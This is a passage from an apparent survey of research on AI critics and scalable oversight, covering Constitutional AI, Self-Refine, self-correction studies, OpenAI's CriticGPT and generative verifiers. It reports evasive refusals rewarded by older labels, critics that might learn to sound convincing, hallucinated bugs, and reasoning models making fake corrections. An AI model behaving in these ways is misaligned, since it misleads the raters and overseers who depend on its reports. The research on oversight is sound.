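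Even if the discriminator is better than the critic, the researchers see reasons not to simply use its score as the reward. They draw on an argument from Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who favour training AI systems on steps that people can follow over training them only on outcomes. When the true outcome is slow or expensive to observe, developers will be tempted to use a stand-in for it, and they will know little about how the resulting system behaves in new situations. A discriminator also learns from human labels, so it may miss whatever people overlook. For example, if nobody knows about a common security vulnerability, no label will mark code as flawed for containing it. A critic might still point out the vulnerability, and a person could then verify it.

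The researchers also tested a version with no person involved. They took pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries and had the largest model write critiques of each. They kept the critique with the highest helpfulness score and used that score to measure how bad the summary was. Sampling more critiques made this score better at picking out the honest summary, but it never did as well as the critiqueability score and seemed to level off below it. One likely cause is that the helpfulness score measured whether a complaint was valid, not how serious it was, so a trivial complaint about a good summary could outweigh a serious one about a bad summary. The researchers concluded that debate might be harder to get working than recursive reward modeling, in which a person can look through several critiques and ignore the bad ones.

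The researchers did not train a model on any of these scores. They wrote in the paper that they hoped to use critiques for a "better training signal on difficult tasks", and the gaps were a way to estimate how well that might work before trying it. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published two months later, similarly described the company's alignment work as a whole as "engineering a scalable training signal" for very capable AI systems. It listed the summary critic among the models meant to assist human evaluation, and warned that such assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

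Critics were meant for use in training from the start, and helping human raters was the way to get there. This was still the plan in June 2024, when OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its process for collecting RLHF ratings. Recursive reward modeling and debate, as the 2022 paper presents them, both have a person judge the critique before it affects the reward. The version that scored summaries without that human judgment was a side experiment, and it did worse than the model's plain yes-or-no judgment.

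## 2022–2023: critiques that no person reads

Six months after the summary study, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a chat model on answers that another model had criticised and rewritten on its own. No rater read the critiques. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels for harm. People supplied a few worked examples and 16 principles in plain English, which the researchers called a constitution. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

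### Constitutional AI's two stages

The first stage uses written critiques. The researchers started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost anything. They gave it 182,831 requests meant to provoke harmful answers, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. When one user wanted help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea. The researchers ran this loop four times per request, picking a principle at random each time.

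They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model, continuing its training on the revised answers. To keep it useful, they mixed in the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. Each harmlessness example paired the original request with a revised answer and left out the critique, so the critiques influenced the new model only through the revisions.

The second stage replaces human preference labels with a model's, and it uses no critiques. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a harmful request. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one of the principles and the two answers, marked A and B. The researchers use the probabilities it assigns to the letters as the label, so if A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3, the label is a 70% preference for A. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons, together with 135,296 in which people had judged helpfulness,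 and then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF. They named the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

In one variant of the second stage, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. This reasoning resembled a critique, but only the choice went into the training data. After arguing for one answer, the model would pick it with near-certainty, so the researchers limited the probability it could give each answer to between 40% and 60%.

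Bai and colleagues also tested whether the first stage needed critiques. They had the model rewrite its answers directly and scored the results with a reward model trained on human judgments of harm. Critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Direct refinement had also been competitive in 2022. The critiques from a model with 52 billion parameters were often inaccurate or overstated. For a request about stealing from a grocery store, the second critique called the revised answer perfect, but the fourth objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although no one had mentioned children. The researchers kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

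Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the one from the second stage significantly more harmless than the one from the first stage, and also more harmless than models trained with RLHF on human harm labels. Part of its lead over the RLHF models may come from a change in instructions. The older human labels had probably rewarded evasive refusals, while the crowdworkers in the final comparison were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request. With too much training, the model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative requests.

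The researchers wrote that their ultimate goal was to make human supervision more efficient, transparent and targeted, "*not* to remove" it entirely. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Lee and colleagues at Google soon extended AI labels to summarization and to helpfulness, which Anthropic had left people to label.

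### Self-Refine: the same loop at the time of answering

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a very similar loop without training anything. A model drafts an answer, writes specific feedback on the draft, and rewrites the draft accordingly, with a separate prompt for each step. This repeats up to four times, and the model can see its earlier drafts and comments each time. In one example, the model wrote a function that added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. In its feedback, it noted that this was slow and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2, which it used in the next version. Because the model isn't trained on the feedback, it may write the slow version again when given the same task.

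Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The feedback contributed to the gain. On code optimisation, ChatGPT's first drafts scored 23.9, and rewriting raised this to 24.8 without feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback and 27.5 with specific feedback.

Mathematics was the exception, with gains of 0 to 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its own solutions, although only about 75% of them were right. If both figures cover the same problems, it approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation, and found that in 94% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place or suggested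 an unsuitable fix.

### The dispute over self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. They tested what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer with no outside information. Some earlier studies had reported large gains on reasoning problems, but they checked each attempt against the answer key and stopped as soon as the answer was right. This procedure never changes a correct answer, so accuracy can't fall.

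Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after up to two rounds of correction.

| Model and test | First answer | Corrected with the answer key | Corrected without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
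| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The models often changed right answers to wrong ones. In one GSM8K problem, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man would spend $75 on yogurt. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a calculation mistake that didn't exist.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a percentage point on each test when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain. The GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo figures come from 200 questions per test, so half a point is one question. The evidence that self-correction failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always did harm.

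Two more objections concerned whether the comparisons were fair. The first was that methods should be compared using equal compute, which Mirzaei also controlled for in 2026. In the test by Huang and colleagues, three copies of ChatGPT that debated over two rounds reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a vote among as many separate answers as the debate generated reached 88.2%. The second was about prompts. Self-Refine had reported a rise from 44% to 67% on a task where ChatGPT had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly state that it had to use them all. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, ChatGPT scored 81.8% on the first try, and the self-correction loop lowered the score to 75.1%.

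The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Madaan and colleagues found almost no gain from self-correction in mathematics, and Huang and colleagues accept that it can work for style and safety. They think this is because a model can usually tell when an answer is inappropriate but struggles to find errors in its own reasoning. This fits Constitutional AI, where the flaws were easy to recognise. Both papers found that corrections improve when the model gets reliable outside information, and Huang and colleagues recommend sources such as unit tests, search engines and separately trained verifiers.

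### What reasoning models changed

Researchers then tried to train models to correct themselves. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported what it called the first significantly positive gain from self-correction without outside information at the time of answering. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. After training, it fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5%. The larger change was in how often it spoiled correct answers, which fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. *ScRPO* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train reflection, so that the model learns from the reward when to correct itself.

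Reasoning models write many passages that look like self-correction, but these passages seem to fix few errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that reflection after a first candidate answer mostly confirmed it. Training on text full of reflection improved accuracy by making the first attempt better. *FoE* (2026) found that self-reflection fixed very few of the errors in a model's reasoning. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct replaced real corrections.

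The 2023 result therefore still holds, but less strongly. *First Try Matters* counts only what happens after a model reaches a candidate answer, so it leaves out mistakes the model catches before then. Models may also be able to correct themselves but rarely do so. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise found that reflection after an answer was mostly shallow, but when researchers explicitly prompted for richer reflection, it corrected 69.3% of the cases in which self-correction had previously failed.

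### How much AI feedback adds

By 2023 many developers of open models had adopted a version of Constitutional AI's second stage. They fine-tuned a small model on a stronger model's answers, then trained it further on an even stronger model's choices between pairs of answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked how much of the resulting gain came from the feedback.

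One study took about 46,000 instructions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of them. For the rest, GPT-4 picked the better of two answers, and the models trained on its choices. GPT-4 also judged the finished models on 805 new instructions, which should have favoured models trained on its choices. Training on these choices raised most models' win rates by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone.

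Then the researchers skipped the feedback and fine-tuned the models on GPT-4's own answers, which worked as well or better for every model they tried. When they used GPT-4 for the first step as well, its feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude filled both roles. Most of the apparent benefit of feedback had come from using a better model for the second step than for the first.

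Sharma and colleagues suggest that a teacher model giving feedback can only choose among the answers it is shown. In their simulation with 100 possible answers, the student model's typical answer ranked around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Learning from the teacher's preferences improved the student, but copying the teacher's answers improved it more.

This result weakens the case for AI preference labels when a stronger model is available to copy. It matters less for a company training its most capable model, which has no stronger model to copy. Anthropic's second stage did improve on its first. The experiment also did not test written critiques, because GPT-4 was prompted to name the better answer without explaining its choice.

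### A better model or a better judge

In the CriticGPT paper, McAleese and colleagues distinguish self-correction from scalable oversight. Self-correction uses extra computation for critiques that improve a model's final answer, while scalable oversight aims to help a person judge the model's answers correctly, not to make the model more capable. They count Constitutional AI as self-correction.

Self-Refine fits that definition because its critiques improve one answer and don't help anyone judge it. Constitutional AI is harder to place. Its first stage runs a self-correction loop, but the improved answers then become training data and permanently change the model. Although Bai and colleagues describe the aim as "scaling supervision", meaning using AI to help people supervise AI more efficiently, the method didn't help anyone judge an answer. People wrote the principles beforehand and compared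 the finished models afterwards, and a model did the judging in between. Constitutional AI is therefore better described as replacing the human judge of harm than as assisting one.

Oversight was still a means to better training, as it had been in 2022. Ideally, McAleese and colleagues would have run RLHF with and without critiques for the raters and compared the resulting models. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, and they noted that critics might also introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. Critiques for oversight and critiques for training therefore differ in what they improve first, but not in what developers eventually want from them. In 2024 and 2025, researchers began to turn written critiques directly into rewards.

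## CriticGPT, 2024: a trained critic for reviewers of code

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family built to help raters. It reads a request and the code ChatGPT wrote in reply, then comments on mistakes in the code. The team took the basic design from OpenAI's 2022 summary critic, which was also built for raters, but used a larger model and real requests from ChatGPT's training data. They also trained CriticGPT with RLHF, whereas the 2022 model had only imitated critiques that people wrote.

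OpenAI's researchers chose code partly because people agree more easily on whether a reported bug is real than on whether a chatbot's conversational reply is good. Bugs in AI-written code also do damage in practice, and OpenAI planned at the time to build an AI assistant for alignment research, which would do a lot of programming. The researchers kept ChatGPT answers in which at least half the lines were Python and cut each one down to its largest block of code. These programs averaged 300 to 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines.

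### Comments on two short programs

In the main example, the task is to write a function that opens a file only if it is in a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's full path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT quoted the line with this check and called it insecure, because users could exploit it "with symlinks or by naming directories similarly". The path of a folder called `/safedir_private` also begins with `/safedir`, so the function would open files in it. A symlink is a file that points to another place on the disk. The function would open one inside `/safedir` even if it pointed outside the folder, because it checks only the link's own path.

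A rater who had never thought of either trick could create such a folder and see the check fail within a minute or two. CriticGPT's suggested fix was less reliable. It recommended `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method. That function compares paths folder by folder, which solves the problem of similar names, but it doesn't follow symlinks. This matters little to a rater, who only has to judge the code.

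CriticGPT also criticized the same program because the function opens files only for reading, although the task did not mention writing, and because the error messages could reveal internal details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated how serious these issues were.

Its comments on a short encryption program were harder to judge. One was that the program throws away the authentication tag, a code that shows whether someone has altered the message. Another was that it imports a library called pycryptodome under the wrong name. The researchers write that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't specify which. It is probably the one about the name, because pycryptodome installs under the name the program used, and the complaint about the tag is correct. A rater who doesn't know the library could easily find both comments equally convincing.

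### From planted bugs to a trained critic

Most of the training data came from a process that McAleese and colleagues call tampering. A rater received a request and ChatGPT's working code, edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had just caught it while reviewing someone else's code. In the paper's example, the task is to make a list of *n* empty lists. ChatGPT's version, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates *n* separate lists. The rater changes this to `[[]] * n`, which prints the same result but repeats a single list *n* times, so an item later added to one of the lists appears in all of them.

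The bug was also supposed to be hard for a model to find. The researchers asked raters to run an existing critic on the damaged code three times. If it found the bug every time, they were to plant a subtler one. This rule mostly filters out bugs that the critic almost always finds. A bug that it catches 90% of the time passes with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, while one that it catches half the time passes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The researchers did not strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for themselves and for the critics. They updated the critic twice over several months of data collection, so raters planted many bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

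The same rater then compared four critiques of the damaged code, three written by models and one based on the rater's own description of the bug. For each critique, the rater used a scale from 1 to 7 to answer these questions:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a small and unhelpful complaint?
- Did it contain a fake problem, or hallucinated bug?
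- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the other three?

Raters tended to overrate their own descriptions but sometimes conceded that a model's critique was better. They had to explain their ratings, and more experienced raters checked some of the work, typically 14% of each person's tasks.

The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF procedure. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and the critic learned to write critiques that this model scored highly. The researchers also trained the reward model on as much ordinary ChatGPT data as their computing budget allowed. The published text lengths imply that the critique data covered about 13,000 requests, of which about 7,300 included a person's description of a bug.

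Because the reward model learned the overall ranking, raters' tastes in style could still influence the critic. Daniel Filan raised this worry with Jan Leike in 2023, suggesting that a critic might learn to write critiques that merely sound good. Planting bugs reduces this risk because the person ranking the critiques knows about at least one real flaw and can check whether each critique mentions it. The rater still has to judge a critique's other claims unaided.

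### Why the bugs had to be planted

In 2022 OpenAI planted flaws only to test its critic, but for CriticGPT planted bugs were also the main training material. McAleese and colleagues planted them to avoid the problems that arise when a rater compares four critiques of an ordinary ChatGPT answer without knowing whether the code contains a bug. The rater may be unable to confirm an obscure claim about a library, and will probably miss a serious bug if all four critiques miss it. Many answers have no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little about finding one, and style then has a large influence on the ranking.

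The researchers also had data to support planting bugs. Two raters comparing the same pair of critiques often disagreed about which was better, especially when the code was a poorly rated answer from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed much more often when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted bugs and ChatGPT's own mistakes, probably because inconsistent rankings had produced a poor reward model. This last result is based on GPT-4's judgments, as the researchers did not have people evaluate these critics.

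A critic might also recognize altered code without understanding what the alteration broke, as an audience member at Leike's 2023 talk had suggested. To check for obvious giveaways, the researchers trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models did poorly, and performance improved smoothly with model size, so the tampering probably left no simple giveaway.

The researchers also used these classifiers to revisit the 2022 question of whether a model can detect flaws that it fails to explain. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model's yes-or-no judgment was therefore not an upper limit on what its critiques could reveal, but the researchers left the question to future work.

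The bugs that people inserted into code to train CriticGPT differ from the ones a model produces, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, since this should result in code that looks more like an AI assistant's usual output.

### A search that trades precision for recall

A critic that reports more problems finds more of the real ones but also raises more false alarms. Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that the critic reports. Suppose a program has four bugs. If a critic reports two of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. If it reports six problems, three of them real, precision falls to 50% but recall rises to 75%.

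RLHF made CriticGPT cautious. Its critiques were much more precise than ChatGPT's, but they could be less thorough on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The researchers attribute this partly to caution and partly to CriticGPT having been trained with less computing power than ChatGPT. CriticGPT had better precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training.

To make the critic more thorough without retraining it, the researchers added a search that runs while it writes, called Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT's critiques consist of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment. The search forces the critic to produce more of these quotations, and the reward model scores the results. It runs for four rounds. In the first round the critic writes four critiques, and the program keeps the two best. In each later round the critic continues both of these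 in four different ways, which gives eight new candidates, and the program again keeps the best two. The total number of candidates is

$$4 + 3 \times (2 \times 4) = 4 \times (2 \times 3 + 1) = 28$$

The program then chooses the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quotations}$$

where λ sets how much the program favours length. To take invented numbers, suppose one critique has two quotations and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five quotations and a score of 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The choice flips at 0.2, where three extra quotations exactly make up for the lower reward score.

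McAleese and colleagues tried four values of λ, which gave critiques at the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of length among those the search produced. Unless noted otherwise, their CriticGPT results use the 50th percentile, where critiques contain four quotations on average. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more thorough, but they did not reach high precision. The researchers did not know which balance of thoroughness and precision would be best for raters whose judgments train a model.

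### How the critic compared with paid reviewers

The researchers paid contractors to review code without help. The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes per task. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. Raters then compared human and model critiques side by side, four at a time, without knowing their source. Nobody rated their own critiques.

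On planted bugs, both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more than the paid reviewers did, and raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to people writing fewer comments when working alone. Reviewers also did not know some of the libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. Much of the models' lead may therefore come from reporting more problems, which raises recall even if the critic understands code no better.

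The test set came from the same process as the training data, which favoured CriticGPT, but raters had deliberately looked for bugs that a critic would sometimes miss, which made the test harder for the models. The reviewers were typical of the people who worked on ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues believe better human reviewers surely exist.

The researchers also tested the critics on code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes. They used answers from ordinary ChatGPT training that a rater had scored low and identified a clear problem in. These bugs were more natural than the planted ones, but less severe on average and easier to find, since a person had already caught each one. Raters' overall preferences on this set were as follows.

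| Comparison | Share of comparisons won | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a reviewer working alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| A reviewer with CriticGPT against a reviewer working alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

In the paper's abstract, McAleese and colleagues report that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, while OpenAI's announcement gives the same rate for raters preferring CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both statements are correct, because both results round to 63%. A 69% interval extends about one standard error to each side, so either true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high sixties.

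If CriticGPT beat people and ChatGPT by the same margin, people and ChatGPT were probably about equal on these natural bugs. ChatGPT had easily beaten the reviewers on planted bugs, so the models' advantage depended heavily on the kind of bug. The result on natural bugs is therefore the better guide to what a critic would add to ordinary ratings, though this set leaves out bugs that raters missed the first time.

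### Reviewers working with the critic

For assisted reviews, the researchers pre-filled the reviewer's form with CriticGPT's comments. The reviewer could keep, delete or edit each comment and add new ones. A comment stayed in the review unless the reviewer removed or changed it, whereas raters in 2022 had to click on a model's critique to adopt it. Reviewers often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

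Reviewers who used CriticGPT wrote much more thorough critiques than those who worked alone, though not more thorough than CriticGPT's. They removed false claims, and their critiques contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but still more than those of people working alone. No search setting let a model match the combination of thoroughness and accuracy that people and CriticGPT reached together. But raters preferred assisted critiques and CriticGPT's critiques to unassisted ones about equally often, so the reviewers' corrections did not clearly raise the overall rating.

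OpenAI wrote in the announcement that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is how often another rater preferred the assisted critique. The Decoder's news report *CriticGPT* paraphrased it as better assessments of ChatGPT's code in 60% of cases, but the researchers did not measure whether help led reviewers to rate the code more accurately, which is what would affect RLHF.

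### Answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. They selected answers that a rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code, and had CriticGPT critique each one. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When a second person rated answers that had been called flawless without seeing a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

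The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If it had reported one in half of the supposedly flawless answers, for example, reviewers would have confirmed problems in 12% of all these answers, twice the unassisted rate rather than four times. Nobody had planted errors in the answers, so the researchers also had no independent way to check whether the reviewers were right to agree with the critic. According to OpenAI, raters sometimes make mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem, so some of the 24% may be such mistakes.

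The experiment is still good evidence that a critic can help people decide which old ratings to recheck, even outside the area it was trained in. The reward model's scores could also help with this. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques scored highly, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem, and the critiques contained fewer hallucinations.

### Training compared with size

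Using a larger model can also produce a better critic. To compare the effects of size and special training, the researchers trained critics of many sizes, using from about one ten-thousandth to all of the computing power that went into GPT-4's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs. At every size, raters preferred the specially trained critics to ordinary ChatGPT-style models prompted to write critiques.

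McAleese and colleagues estimated from the trend among the ChatGPT-style models that such a model would need about 30 times more pre-training compute than GPT-4 to match CriticGPT without the search. They call this a naive extrapolation. It extends the trend well past GPT-4, the largest model they tested, and applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained to find. The advantage of special training would probably be smaller on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The estimate still suggests that a modest amount of targeted human data can improve this one skill as much as a large increase in pre-training compute.

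### Choosing between a right and a wrong program

Programming contest problems come with automatic tests that show whether a solution is correct. The researchers used these tests to measure directly whether a critic helps raters choose between two answers. They had ChatGPT attempt hard contest problems many times and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. A critic wrote a critique of each, and a contractor had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code.

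The critic did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect the test was unequal, because they had to generate many solutions to find pairs that people would struggle with but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They also used an early critic without the search. They thought the result might change with enough computing power for the critic, but they did not study this in depth.

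This is the only experiment in the paper that measures whether raters judge more accurately with a critic. The summary critic of 2022 had not clearly helped with comparisons either. Both teams found clearer benefits when they counted the flaws people reported. A critic may help people list flaws without changing which answer they choose. If one program crashes and another has a subtle security hole, a rater who learns about the hole will often still prefer the second program.

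### The experiment that was not run

McAleese and colleagues did not run the comparison they considered ideal, between models trained on ratings made with and without the critic. Two groups of raters could compare the same ChatGPT answers, one group with the critic and one without. The researchers would train a reward model on each group's comparisons, then use each reward model to train a copy of the same starting model. They could then use programming tasks with automatic tests to see which model wrote more correct code.

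The researchers also did not know the best setting for the search, so they would have had to repeat the whole procedure for each balance of precision and recall, which they considered too expensive. A fair version of the experiment would also have to give both groups the same amount of paid time, because reviewers took about 50 minutes to write one critique, and a company could spend the same money on more ordinary comparisons.

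"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" assumes that catching more bugs would improve the model, but warns that the critic could introduce consistent biases. Raters' unrelated mistakes tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias in the critic tends not to, because it can affect every rater in the same way.

CriticGPT's comments on another encryption program suggest what such a habit might look like. It complained that the program had no error handling for messages that weren't text, which may or may not matter for a short function. As an invented example, suppose two programs are equally good but only one has this error handling, and raters without help split evenly between them. The critic then complains every time the error handling is missing. If three in ten raters decide on that basis and the rest still split evenly, 65% will choose the program with the extra code. RLHF amplifies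 such a preference, so the model could end up adding error handling everywhere, even though no rater made an obvious mistake.

Hallucinated bugs could cause similar harm, and the researchers considered CriticGPT's hallucination rate quite high, although it was lower than ChatGPT's. They also acknowledged that the critic worked on short programs and could not look through a project with many files. The study covered only problems that a critic can point to in one place, but real bugs can be spread over many lines. The researchers did not know whether a critic could serve as the first of several assistants, as recursive reward modeling requires. They did not release their data because it came from the production version of ChatGPT, so outside researchers cannot simply repeat the study. They noted that tools for finding bugs could also help attackers, but did not think CriticGPT was good enough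 to change the balance in cybersecurity.

### The plan for OpenAI's own raters

OpenAI announced CriticGPT on 27 June 2024 and wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT-like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline" to give raters explicit AI assistance. It planned to scale up the work but did not give a date or say which ratings the critics would help with. McAleese and colleagues wrote in the paper that few studies had tracked raters' productivity and the quality of the final model over long periods of real use of such tools. Using critics in OpenAI's own rating process would have been an opportunity for such a study.

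By then, OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, whose scalable oversight group produced CriticGPT. The company had set up the team in 2023 to work on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI then broke up the team and told Bloomberg that it was integrating the members into other research projects, according to NE Herald's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reported that co-founder John Schulman became the company's scientific lead for alignment work.

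Schulman left in August for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined, according to Fortune (2024). A later report in Fortune (2024) listed Jeffrey Wu and Steven Bills, who had worked on the 2022 summary critic, among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI. OpenAI lost several people who had shaped its work on critics, but their departures do not show that it dropped the plan. It announced the plan more than a month after disbanding the team, and some of the CriticGPT researchers stayed.

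One of them was Maja Trębacz, who had devised the search. In December 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) described a newer OpenAI model that reviews code for programmers. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had influenced their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They were comparing it with a tool for programmers, so the remark doesn't show whether OpenAI's raters ever used a critic like it. Neither this post nor Trębacz's talk of the same title mentions the plan to help raters. Trębacz and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code.

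## 2024–2025: turning written critiques into rewards

A comment from CriticGPT could influence training only after a rater had read it and changed a rating. To leave out the rater, researchers have to turn the comment into a score. An ordinary reward model produces a score without writing anything. In August 2024, two months after OpenAI announced CriticGPT, two teams published models that write an assessment of an answer before scoring it, which researchers call generative reward models. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists the explanations and suggestions in such critiques as advantages, but when a developer converts a critique into a score, the model in training receives only the score.

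### Reasoning before a yes or no

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, started with problems that have a right answer. Most verifiers, which judge whether a solution is correct, are classifiers that read a problem and a solution and output one number between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, instead trained a language model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. They used the probability of "Yes" as the score, much as Saunders and colleagues had done in 2022.

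In a stronger version, the model checks the solution step by step in writing before it answers. Its reasoning can differ from one attempt to the next, so the researchers sample several checks and average the results:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the solution, and $v_i$ is the text of the $i$-th check. Zhang and colleagues used 32 checks. With only three checks, ending with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the score would be 0.4.

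In one problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at a 20% discount. He saves $34, but the solution applied the discount to $10 instead of $20 and concluded that he saves $42. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier detected the missing $10 and gave it 0.0015. The verifier was much less certain about a wrong solution to an algebra problem, which received a combined score of 0.438 from its 32 checks, only slightly below the midpoint. The classifier gave that solution 0.827.

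People wrote the critiques used to train OpenAI's 2022 critic and some of those used to train CriticGPT. Zhang and colleagues used no human critiques for mathematics. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote both the solutions and the checks. The researchers could discard any check that reached the wrong verdict, but a model that guesses gets half its verdicts right, so many poor checks would have survived. To improve the checks, they also showed Gemini another solution that reached the correct answer. They left this reference out of the training data, so the verifier had to learn to work without it.

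With best-of-N sampling, the verifier raised the share of GSM8K grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised the share on harder competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. On those problems, it needed about five candidate solutions to match what a classifier achieved with 32. Its advantage over the classifier was smaller on four mathematics topics from a standard multiple-choice test, ranging from 0.5 points (elementary mathematics) to 3.5 points (abstract algebra).

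Without the written check, the verifier was only about as good as a classifier or slightly better, so most of the gain came from the text. The critique-based score of 2022 did worse than a plain yes-or-no judgment, but it rated a single complaint, while the text here leads to a verdict on the whole solution.

Only the model that wrote a check reads it, and a program then takes the probability that model assigns to one word. Zhang and colleagues measured the verifier against answer keys and did not test whether its checks helped a person. They also filtered the training examples by verdict, so a check with faulty reasoning could remain if its verdict was correct.

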